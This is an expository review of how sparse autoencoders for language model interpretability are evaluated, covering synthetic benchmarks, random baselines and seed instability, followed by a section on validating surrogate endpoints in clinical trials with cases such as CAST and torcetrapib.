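To test whether trained SAEs miss features, researchers need data whose features they already know. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used board games, where each position has known facts that a model ought to represent, such as a knight on F3. But the model may organize those facts differently, as the Othello model did when it represented "my" stones instead of black ones. Synthetic activations avoid this uncertainty because the researcher builds them from chosen directions.

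Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs every advantage, with exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.)

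In the first version of the test, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of 3,200. Every feature was equally common, so rarity can't explain this failure. TopK SAEs, however, recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its rigid limit on the number of active latents for each activation, which leaves training less room to find another solution.

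In the second version, the most common features fired on about 6% of activations and the rarest on about 3 in a million. Each of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. The formula for rare features predicts this pattern.

The test may be harder than a real language model because its features are more crowded. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical feature has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.36 with its nearest neighbor. In *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a larger benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the figure is about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would be similarly crowded if it had a billion features. About 34 of the benchmark's features are active at a time, and some are correlated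 or arranged in hierarchies, so that a feature like "golden retriever" can fire only when "dog" does.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on this data, fewer than the number of features in it, because the same is probably true of SAEs for language models. Matryoshka SAEs had the most accurate latents despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to explain what the previous ones left over, had the best reconstruction but poor latents.

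To find out why, the researchers varied the number of dimensions. As the features became more crowded, the matching pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance, but their latents matched the true features less well. Overlap between crowded features seems to give a flexible encoder more ways to build a good reconstruction from the wrong latents. Anyone choosing the SAE with the best fidelity would have picked the matching pursuit design.

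Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, where fidelity did rank them correctly. The table gives their results with 20 active latents. The last column is the average cosine similarity between each true feature and the latent closest to it.

| Design | Variance explained | Match with true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 89.7% | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 84.4% | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 79.9% | 0.32 |
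| Matryoshka | 77.3% | 0.31 |

Korznikov and colleagues cite these numbers as further evidence that high explained variance can go with poor recovery, and in absolute terms they are right. But the design with the best reconstruction also had the best latents. Matryoshka comes last here and first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's runs on the same benchmark, presumably because the two groups used different training settings and somewhat different measures of recovery. Whether the dictionary with higher fidelity is the better one thus depends on which designs are compared and how they were trained.

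### When the correct dictionary scores worse

If an SAE can use too few latents per token, the correct dictionary can have a larger error than an incorrect one. Suppose features A and B are at right angles and both have size 1. Half of all tokens contain A alone, half contain both A and B, and the SAE can use only one latent per token. With one latent for A and one for B, it reconstructs the first kind of token exactly but leaves out either A or B from the second, for a mean squared error of 0.5. If the second latent points along A + B instead, the error is zero. That latent still fires whenever B is present, so it works as a detector for B. But its direction contains A and B equally, so using it to steer the model toward B would also add A.

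*Sparse but Wrong* shows that training an SAE to reduce error can lead it to learn the wrong features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso created data from 50 features at right angles to each other, with randomly chosen correlations and 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. They then built an SAE by hand from the true features and restricted it to the same L0. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE. With an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one, though their latents barely resembled the features.

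In a smaller test with five features, an SAE that started from the correct solution moved away from it when its L0 was 1.8 instead of 2. Each latent mixed in a positive component of any feature that tended to occur with its own and a negative component of any feature that tended not to. Negative correlations are very common in language, so a latent for French poetry could contain a small negative component of a feature for Harry Potter.

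This undermines the standard practice of comparing designs by plotting fidelity against L0. Below the true L0, a method that found the correct features would score lower on fidelity than one that didn't, and nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it indirectly. If latents don't mix features, most of them should barely overlap with an arbitrary activation, so the overlap should be lowest at the right L0. In tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and probes that used a few latents also did best near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

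A suitable L0 isn't enough for an SAE to recover the features, since the SAEs that found 3 of 3,200 features had exactly the right L0. *Sparse but Wrong* has one feature for every two dimensions, while the test by Korznikov and colleagues is far more crowded, with 32 features for every dimension.

### Random models and random latents

Researchers can also run an SAE where it should fail and see whether its scores drop. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on untrained transformers with random weights. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) recount in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that a language model could still write plausible descriptions of what made the latents fire. This can happen because a random transformer still passes on information about the words it receives. A latent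 that fires on one word is easy to describe, so describable latents are not proof of a learned concept.

Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the language model. They compared fully trained 73,728-latent SAEs for Gemma-2-2B to three restricted versions. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In the soft-frozen-decoder version, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder weights that help determine when each latent fires stayed random, and only the thresholds and the decoder were trained.

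The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents. The probing score is the accuracy of a probe that uses one or five latents, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
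|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the restricted SAEs "match" the trained ones. The close matches come from comparing the trained SAE with whichever restricted version did best on each measure, and no single version was close on all of them. In tests over several layers and models, with only three seeds each, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

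The restricted SAEs are also less random than their names suggest. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to it. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is far above chance, and these SAEs can still learn a lot. In both versions with a restricted decoder, the encoder was also free to learn when each latent should fire, and a probe depends on when latents fire.

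The comparison between the two decoders is stronger evidence against using fidelity as a guide. The frozen decoder explained far less variance than the soft-frozen one, and its latents were better for probing but worse for editing. A developer who chose between them by explained variance would therefore pick the wrong one for probing.

### Features that change with the training seed

If an SAE finds the model's own features, a second SAE with different starting weights should find them too. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. They treated two latents as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

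Higher fidelity did not make the latents more reproducible. The table shows a selection of their SAEs.

| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |

Allowing TopK more active latents raised both explained variance and instability. JumpReLU reached the same fidelity with a third as many unstable latents. The old ReLU design was the most stable of the four but the worst at reconstruction. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of the latents in the main TopK setup were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

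Reconstruction can also stop improving long before dictionaries trained from different seeds agree. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu tracked both during training on a small transformer that had learned an arithmetic task. Reconstruction loss leveled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), while agreement between the dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. In *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs trained with limited compute appeared to have converged on reconstruction, so a developer who watched only the loss would have stopped training, but their directions agreed hardly better than those of random dictionaries, within 1.5% of the chance level.

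Agreement between seeds can also mislead. Liu found that restarting inactive latents during training raised average similarity between seeds to 0.89 at epoch 10, but it then fell below that of SAEs trained without restarts. An average can also stay steady while the individual features recovered change from seed to seed. In small synthetic dictionaries, Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, found that 55% of the true features switched between recovered and missed across three seeds, while the average similarity between features and their best latents moved by no more than 0.0054. A single SAE with a good average may therefore miss the particular feature someone needs.

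### Replies from defenders of SAEs

Most of the replies defend SAEs but don't defend using fidelity to evaluate them. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE design also train the restricted versions and report the difference on each measure.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable latents, those that change between seeds, matter little. They removed stable latents from an SAE and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable latents fire less often. Removing the stable latents reduced explained variance and worsened GPT-2's predictions much more. The unstable latents also tended to have trivial meanings. Substrings were mentioned in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents, which more often corresponded to phrases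 or broader meanings. In a GPT-2 with random weights, almost no latents were stable, so checking reproducibility revealed a failure that was not apparent from the automatic descriptions.

This is good evidence that stable latents account for most of the SAE's average performance. It is weaker evidence that a monitor can ignore the unstable ones, because a rare but important feature would barely affect explained variance or average prediction loss. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones.

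Unstable latents may also be less arbitrary than they look. Gerasimov and colleagues found that they lie in a smaller subspace than the stable ones, and that this subspace changes little between seeds. Two SAEs can cover the same subspace with different sets of directions. The researchers reproduced the effect with 100 synthetic features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Latents for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while latents for the other 80 nearly always did. A probe that uses many latents could still read such a subspace reliably, but a label attached to one latent would not carry over to the next SAE. Korznikov and colleagues consider this a serious problem, since people usually label and steer latents one at a time.

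Several groups have reduced the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many SAEs, kept the ones that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It was more stable than an ordinary SAE, explained nearly as much variance and held up on SAEBench's practical tests. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each latent's encoder weights to its decoder direction, which improved agreement between seeds on Gemma 2 2B.

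Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make the broadest case for continuing to work on SAEs. SAEs fall short even in SynthSAEBench, where every feature is a direction by construction, so concepts that aren't directions, which critics sometimes blame, can't explain all of the failures. At least some of the problem lies in the design and training of SAEs, which researchers can improve. There is also a lot of room for improvement, since the best SAE latents detected the true features with an F1 of about 0.88, while ordinary supervised probes on the same activations reached 0.97. F1 combines missed detections and false alarms into a score with a maximum of 1. The probes, however, learned from labels for every feature, which nobody has for the concepts inside a language model.

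## What makes a surrogate endpoint valid

Medical researchers often can't wait for the outcome they care about (the true outcome), so they measure an earlier one in its place (the surrogate endpoint). *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes a set of breast cancer trials in which it took about 13 years for 20% of the patients to die, but only about six years for 20% to have either died or had their cancer return. A trial that used death or recurrence as a surrogate for death could finish in about half the time. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20–78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition.

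Whether a surrogate is valid depends on how the treatment Z, the surrogate S and the true outcome T are related. Suppose researchers randomly assign patients to a new blood pressure drug or a placebo. Z is 1 for the drug and 0 for the placebo, S records whether a patient's blood pressure is under control after six months, and T records whether the patient has a stroke within five years. The researchers want to know what they can conclude about the drug's effect on strokes if they measure only blood pressure.

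### Why a correlate is not yet a surrogate

A surrogate endpoint must let researchers predict what happens to the true outcome when a treatment changes the surrogate. Researchers usually justify a surrogate by its correlation with the outcome, but a correlation may not be enough to predict the effect of a treatment. It is enough for prognosis, where a doctor only needs to identify which patients are in danger.

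A measure that correlates with an outcome is not necessarily a valid surrogate for it. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) gives the example of pregnant women with HIV. Women with fewer CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are more likely to pass the virus to their children. But a drug that raised the CD4 count late in pregnancy would not protect the child, because the amount of virus in the mother's body determines both the count and the risk. Similarly, cancer patients whose tumors shrink during treatment live longer than those whose tumors don't. The shrinkage may have prolonged their lives, or these patients may have been stronger and would have lived longer anyway.

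### Prentice's criteria

The first formal definition came from the statistician Ross Prentice. According to Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, S is a surrogate for T if a test of whether the treatment affects S is also a valid test of whether it affects T. If f(T | Z) is the distribution of outcomes among patients who receive treatment Z, and f(T) is the distribution among all patients, the definition requires that

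f(S | Z) = f(S) exactly when f(T | Z) = f(T)

Checking this directly would take a large number of trials. Prentice therefore derived conditions that researchers can check in a single trial that measures both S and T. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, list four:

1. f(T | Z) ≠ f(T): the treatment affects the true outcome.
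2. f(S | Z) ≠ f(S): the treatment affects the surrogate.
3. f(T | S) ≠ f(T): the surrogate is related to the true outcome.
4. f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S): among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the outcome doesn't depend on the treatment.

The fourth is the most demanding. Suppose 2% of patients with controlled blood pressure have a stroke and 10% of the others do, and these rates are the same on the drug and on the placebo. If 30% of the placebo group have controlled blood pressure, their stroke rate is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.6%. If the drug raises that share to 60%, the rate falls to 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%. Since the rates of 2% and 10% are fixed, the drug can prevent strokes only by bringing more people's blood pressure under control, so if it has no effect on blood pressure control (S), it can have no effect on strokes (T).

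Conversely, if S has only two values, the criteria imply that a treatment that affects S also affects T. With three or more values, a treatment can change S in ways whose effects on T cancel. Buyse and Molenberghs gave an example where 20%, 50% and 80% of patients at the three levels of the surrogate have the event, whichever treatment they receive. The control group has 50, 300 and 150 patients at the three levels, and the treated group has 150, 100 and 250. The treatment moves patients from the middle level to both extremes, but each group of 500 still has 280 events. All the criteria hold except the first, and a trial that measured only the surrogate would have found a large effect on it.

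Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea. The fourth criterion requires the surrogate to have the same relationship to the outcome under every treatment being compared, and he doubted that many markers would meet it. For example, lowering a risk factor late in life may never fully make up for the years when it was high. Two patients with the same blood pressure today could then have different risks if only one of them needed a drug to reach it.

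### Low power and hidden common causes

The fourth criterion is also hard to confirm, because it requires that an effect be absent. Researchers test whether the treatment still affects T after they adjust for S, and the surrogate passes if they find no effect. But a small trial can easily miss a real effect, so a poor surrogate is more likely to pass in a small trial than in a large one.

Buyse and Molenberghs show that a surrogate can meet all four criteria without strong evidence that it is valid. They use a trial of interferon in 190 patients with macular degeneration, an eye disease. The true outcome was losing at least three lines on a vision chart after one year, and the surrogate was losing at least two lines after six months. Interferon raised the odds of the true outcome by a factor of 1.93. After adjustment for the surrogate, the factor was 1.44 and no longer statistically significant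 (p = 0.34). The surrogate therefore met all four criteria, but the trial was too small to confirm or rule out the remaining effect. When they instead counted the letters patients could read, interferon had no significant effect at six months or one year, so the same trial failed the first two criteria.

The first criterion requires a clear effect on the true outcome, but researchers usually want a surrogate because such effects are hard to establish. Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, found that four of their five data sets did not meet the first three criteria together, in each case because a treatment effect was not significant.

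A larger trial would solve these problems, but it would not remove the effect of unmeasured common causes of S and the outcome. Randomization makes the treated and control groups alike at the start of the trial, but S is measured after treatment begins, so treated and untreated patients with the same S may differ in other ways. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) notes that Prentice's method ignores this possibility and therefore can't support causal claims about a surrogate.

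Suppose half of all patients are robust and half are frail, and nobody records which. Without treatment, 90% of robust patients and 50% of frail patients survive, or 70% overall, and a blood marker improves only in the robust patients. Drug A improves the marker in everyone and, by a separate mechanism, raises the survival of frail patients to 90%. Patients whose marker improves then have a 90% survival rate with or without the drug, so all four criteria hold, however large the trial. Yet improving the marker has no effect on survival. Drug B improves the marker in everyone and does nothing else. Anyone who relied on the validation from drug A would expect drug B to raise survival to 90%, but survival would stay at 70%.

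### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed estimating how much of the treatment effect a surrogate accounts for, since failing to find a remaining effect is such weak evidence. If β is the effect of the treatment on the true outcome and β(S) is the effect that remains after adjustment for the surrogate, the proportion explained is

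PE = (β − β(S)) / β = 1 − β(S)/β

A surrogate that meets the fourth criterion has a PE of 1. Freedman and colleagues applied the formula to a trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug in 3,806 men, with cholesterol as the surrogate for heart disease. The drug's effect on the log odds of heart disease was −0.261 before adjusting for cholesterol and −0.131 after. Cholesterol therefore appeared to explain half of the benefit, but the 95% confidence interval for the PE ran from 0.07 to 5.91.

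The interval is so wide because β is in the denominator and was only about twice its standard error, which measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance. Freedman and colleagues calculated how large an effect a trial would need to be more decisive. Even if a surrogate explains the whole treatment effect, a trial with an effect of two standard errors has at best a 39% chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least half of it. With an effect of four standard errors, that chance rises to 92%, but the chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least three quarters is still only 25%. Few trials find effects that large, and a surrogate is less necessary when they do.

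PE also has a problem that more data can't fix: it isn't a proportion. Suppose a treatment raises both S and T by 4 points on average, and that patients differ from their group's average by about 10 points on S and 5 on T, always in step. Then T can be calculated exactly from the other two:

T = constant + 0.5 × S + 2 × Z

The total effect is 4 and the effect after adjustment is 2, so PE is 50%. If patients differed by 20 points on T instead of 5, the equation would be T = constant + 2 × S − 4 × Z, and PE would be 200%. In both cases S predicts T without error and the treatment has the same effect on S as on T, so the surrogate could hardly be better. Molenberghs and colleagues use a general version of this example to show that PE mixes three quantities: how closely S and T agree within patients, how large the treatment effect on T is relative to the effect on S, and how much S and T each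 vary, which has nothing to do with the quality of the surrogate.

### Association between patients and between trials

In 2000 Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues proposed using many trials instead of one and measuring two associations separately. For patient j in trial i, their model is

S(ij) = μ(Si) + α(i) × Z(ij) + e(Sij)

T(ij) = μ(Ti) + β(i) × Z(ij) + e(Tij)

μ(Si) and μ(Ti) are the control-group averages in trial i, α(i) is the treatment's effect on the surrogate in that trial, and β(i) is its effect on the true outcome. The last term in each equation is the patient's deviation from their group's average.

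The individual-level association is the squared correlation between the two deviations. It shows whether patients who do unusually well on S, compared with others on the same treatment in the same trial, also do unusually well on T. The trial-level association comes from a regression in which each trial counts as one observation:

β(i) = θ₀ + θ₁ × α(i) + θ₂ × μ(Si) + error

The R² of this regression, called the trial-level R², is the share of the variation in effects on the true outcome that the results on the surrogate account for. Many analyses leave out the μ(Si) term and regress the effect on T on the effect on S alone. Trial-level R² is the quantity that matters to someone testing a new treatment, who will know its effect on S and wants to predict its effect on T.

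The two associations can differ greatly. The table shows five invented trials, each large enough for chance to be negligible. In every control group, the marker improves in 40% of patients. Of those patients, 90% survive, compared with 30% of the rest, so 54% survive overall.

| Trial | Marker improved, treated group | Survival if improved / if not, treated group | Overall survival, treated group | Effect on marker | Effect on survival |
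|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 88% / 28% | 58% | +10 | +4 |
| 2 | 55% | 79% / 19% | 52% | +15 | −2 |
| 3 | 60% | 84% / 24% | 60% | +20 | +6 |
| 4 | 65% | 75% / 15% | 54% | +25 | 0 |
| 5 | 70% | 74% / 14% | 56% | +30 | +2 |

In all ten groups, survival is 60 points higher among patients whose marker improved, so the marker is an excellent guide to an individual's prospects. But the regression of the last column on the one before it gives

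effect on survival = 2.8 − 0.04 × effect on marker

with an R² of 0.01. The treatment with the largest effect on the marker did less for survival than the one with the smallest. If survival had stayed at 90% and 30% in the treated groups, each additional point on the marker would have added 0.6 points of survival, and R² would have been 1.

Buyse and colleagues discuss a similar result from 12 real breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients. Patients whose tumors had disappeared by the time of surgery later relapsed or died at less than half the rate of other patients, but the trial-level R² was 0.03, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.25.

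Buyse and colleagues give several reasons for such a gap. The treatment may affect survival without acting through the marker, as a toxic drug does. A common cause, such as disease stage, may produce the correlation between patients. Doctors may also choose later treatment based on the marker. If they give stronger drugs after surgery to patients whose tumors remain, and those drugs work, a treatment that clears fewer tumors can lead to the same survival as one that clears more. The trial-level association can then vanish even if the marker is a true cause of survival.

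The gap can also be in the opposite direction. The table shows results from four of the data sets that Molenberghs and colleagues analyzed, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. They often used treatment centers or individual investigators as the units instead of trials, because they had too few trials.

| Condition | Surrogate and true outcome | Proportion explained | Individual-level R² | Trial-level R² |
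|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | Vision at 6 months, vision at 1 year | 0.61 [−0.19, 1.41] | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Ovarian cancer | Time to progression or death, survival | 1.34 [0.73, 1.95] | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Colorectal cancer | Time to progression or death, survival | 0.51 [−4.97, 5.99] | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Schizophrenia | Symptom scale, doctor's overall rating | 0.81 [0.46, 1.67] | 0.51 | 0.56 |

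In macular degeneration, the association is weaker between patients than between centers. Molenberghs and colleagues suggest measurement error as the cause. A noisy measurement gives little information about one patient, but averaging over many patients cancels much of the noise.

The ovarian cancer result is the strongest in the table, but it has little practical value. The disease may take years to progress, and death typically follows within months of progression, so using the surrogate would save a trial little time.

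A high R² can also come from overfitting the model to the available trials. In *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015) guard against this by hiding the effect on the true outcome in one trial at a time, predicting it from the surrogate and the other trials, and checking whether the observed effect falls within the predicted range. Molenberghs and colleagues ran a similar check on the ovarian cancer data. For a trial with 274 patients, the model predicted an effect on survival of 0.17, and the observed effect was 0.14.

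### The surrogate threshold effect

A perfect surrogate would have a trial-level R² of 1, but no real one does, and it is unclear whether 0.6 or 0.8 is good enough. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* (Sofeu and Rondeau, 2020) describes another problem, raised by Mitchell Gail and colleagues. When researchers use a surrogate with an R² below 1 to predict a treatment's effect on the true outcome, some error remains however large the new trial is. If they measured the true outcome directly, they could make the error as small as they like by enrolling more patients.

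Tomasz Burzykowski and Buyse responded in 2006 with the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate from which researchers can predict a nonzero effect on the true outcome. It is the value s that solves

predicted effect on T given s − 1.96 × standard deviation of the prediction = 0

Suppose a set of trials gives a predicted effect on survival of 0.5 × s − 1 percentage points, where s is the effect on the marker, and the prediction has a standard deviation of 2 points. The lower limit of the 95% prediction interval is then 0.5 × s − 1 − 1.96 × 2, which reaches zero when s is about 9.8. A new drug therefore has to improve the marker by about 10 points before its developers can be confident that it improves survival at all. If the standard deviation were 4, this threshold would be 17.7.

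The threshold is easier to judge than R² because it is in the units of the marker. If the best existing drugs improve the marker by 12 points, they exceed a threshold of 9.8 but fall short of one of 17.7. The five invented trials have no threshold because the regression line is almost flat and the effects on survival are scattered widely around it. No improvement in the marker would be large enough to justify predicting a benefit.

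### Principal stratification

In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a different approach, called principal stratification. Each patient has two potential values of the surrogate, one with the treatment and one without, though researchers can observe only one of them. The method groups patients by this pair of values. If the surrogate is a marker that either improves or doesn't, there are four groups, depending on whether it would improve both with and without the treatment, only with it, only without it, or in neither case. Because both values are fixed before anyone is treated, comparing treated and untreated patients within a group is fair, unlike comparing patients who end up with the same S.

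*Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) explains that Frangakis and Rubin required the treatment to have no effect on T in the groups whose surrogate it leaves unchanged. Checking this requirement would still not reveal that drug A works by a separate mechanism, because the frail patients the drug protects are also the ones whose marker it improves.

In practice, nobody can see which group a patient belongs to, so estimates depend on assumptions that researchers can't fully check against the data. Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, found the idea elegant but wrote that it had not yet led to convincing applications. Statisticians have since extended it to more types of outcome.

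### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate that is correlated with better outcomes and still do harm. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The table gives an invented example.

| Group | Marker improved | Survival if improved | Survival if not | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 40% | 90% | 60% | 72% |
| Treated | 70% | 75% | 45% | 66% |

The treatment improves the marker in an additional 30% of patients, and in both groups survival is 30 points higher among patients whose marker improved. Yet the treatment causes 60 additional deaths per 1,000 patients treated. If it had changed only the marker, survival would have risen by 0.3 × 30 = 9 points, from 72% to 81%. But it also has a toxic effect that lowers survival by 15 points whether or not the marker improves. Researchers who measured only the marker would conclude that the treatment worked,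 but if they also measured survival, they would see that treated patients do worse at both values of the marker.

Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list two other ways the paradox can arise. One is an unmeasured common cause of the surrogate and the outcome. The other is that the treatment may help the surrogate in some patients and affect the outcome in others. Suppose that, among 100 patients, a drug improves the marker in 40 whose survival doesn't depend on it and worsens it in 10 whose survival does. The number of patients with a good marker rises by 30, and 10 patients die. This can happen even if the drug has no toxic effect of its own and the marker does affect survival.

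We can estimate the risk from the results of earlier trials. If the effects on S and T follow a joint normal distribution across trials, the probability of harm depends on the predicted effect on T divided by its standard deviation. In the example with a threshold of 9.8, a drug that improves the marker by 6 points has a predicted benefit of 2 points with a standard deviation of 2, which gives it a 16% chance of reducing survival. At 10 points, the chance is about 2%. Treatments with small effects can therefore do harm even when the effects on S and T are strongly correlated. If nearly every treatment of that type has a large benefit, a surrogate may be safe enough despite a weak correlation. These probabilities assume that the new treatment resembles the earlier ones.

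### Context of use

A marker is validated as a surrogate for a particular class of treatments in a particular population. Prentice made the dependence on treatment part of his definition. He wrote that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a comparison of drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking could be a surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of educational programs, but it would be useless in a trial of a pill meant to prevent cancer in people who continue to smoke.

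The true outcome also has to be specified. Fleming and Powers describe an analysis of blood pressure as a surrogate, based on trials with 500,000 patients in total. The analysis examined several drug classes separately, in case their side effects differed. A drug's effect on blood pressure predicted its effect on strokes very well, on heart attacks less well and on heart failure poorly.

A surrogate can become less reliable as medical care changes, even when the marker, outcome and disease stay the same. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease progressed or the patient died was once an excellent surrogate for survival, with a trial-level R² of 0.98 across 10 trials. Buyse and colleagues report that it was 0.46 in a later analysis of 22 trials. By then, patients whose cancer had progressed could receive more effective drugs, so survival depended less on their first treatment.

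Researchers can sometimes extend a validation to similar treatments. Prentice thought that if advanced breast cancer proved a good surrogate for death in a trial of one mammography program, it might also serve for programs with a different screening schedule. But Fleming and Powers advise against extending a validation to a drug that works in a new way. Such a drug may affect the disease through pathways the marker doesn't reflect, or have side effects the earlier drugs lacked, and the earlier trials contain no information about either.

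## How surrogate endpoints have failed and succeeded in medicine

The surrogate paradox has occurred in real trials. In the best-known case, the treatment killed patients whose irregular heartbeats had caused them little or no trouble.

### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, many people have early, extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and these people face a higher risk of sudden death. Encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors had reason to hope the drugs would also save lives.

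The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in survivors who had at least six extra beats per hour. All patients first took encainide, flecainide or moricizine while a portable monitor recorded their heartbeat. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and only these patients were then compared on drug or placebo (*Preliminary report*, 1989). Everyone in the drug group had therefore already responded well on the surrogate.

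After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The drugs should have made fatal arrhythmias and nonfatal cardiac arrests rarer, but there were 33 of these events on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial.

By the final count, 63 patients had died on the two drugs and 26 on placebo. Fainting, heart failure and new nonfatal rhythm problems were about equally common in both groups, so tracking those complications instead of deaths would have missed the danger.

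The investigators could not explain the extra deaths. CAST also does not settle whether the extra heartbeats contribute to sudden death, because the death counts show only the drugs' net effect. The extra beats may only be a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them does nothing. Or suppressing them may help a little, while the drugs do more harm in some other way.

### Torcetrapib and cholesterol

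Patients with low levels of HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have more heart attacks, even when a statin has lowered their LDL, the "bad" kind. The drug torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol between the particles that carry it in the blood. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) tested whether the drug would reduce heart attacks and other major cardiovascular events.

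Barter and colleagues gave 15,067 patients the statin atorvastatin and randomly assigned them to take either torcetrapib or a placebo with it. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group, according to a summary in the medical digest NEJM Clinician. LDL had also fallen. The trial was due to follow patients for an average of 4.5 years, but it ended after a median of 550 days because more patients were dying on torcetrapib than on the placebo. Patients on torcetrapib also had more heart attacks and strokes.

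Torcetrapib raised blood pressure, which seemed likely to be part of the explanation. But the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more had lower mortality than those whose pressure rose less. This doesn't rule out blood pressure as a cause, since the trial did not assign patients to large or small increases, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The investigators also suspected a rise in the hormone aldosterone, or the blocking of the protein itself, but reached no firm conclusion.

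The earlier evidence for cholesterol as a surrogate had been fairly good. The biostatistician Thomas Fleming reviewed it in a talk published in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). In 50 trials of early treatments, including diets and older drugs, LDL fell by about 10%, but overall survival did not change because a rise in other deaths offset the drop in deaths from heart disease. Statins lowered LDL by about 30%, and larger reductions with statins did predict longer survival.

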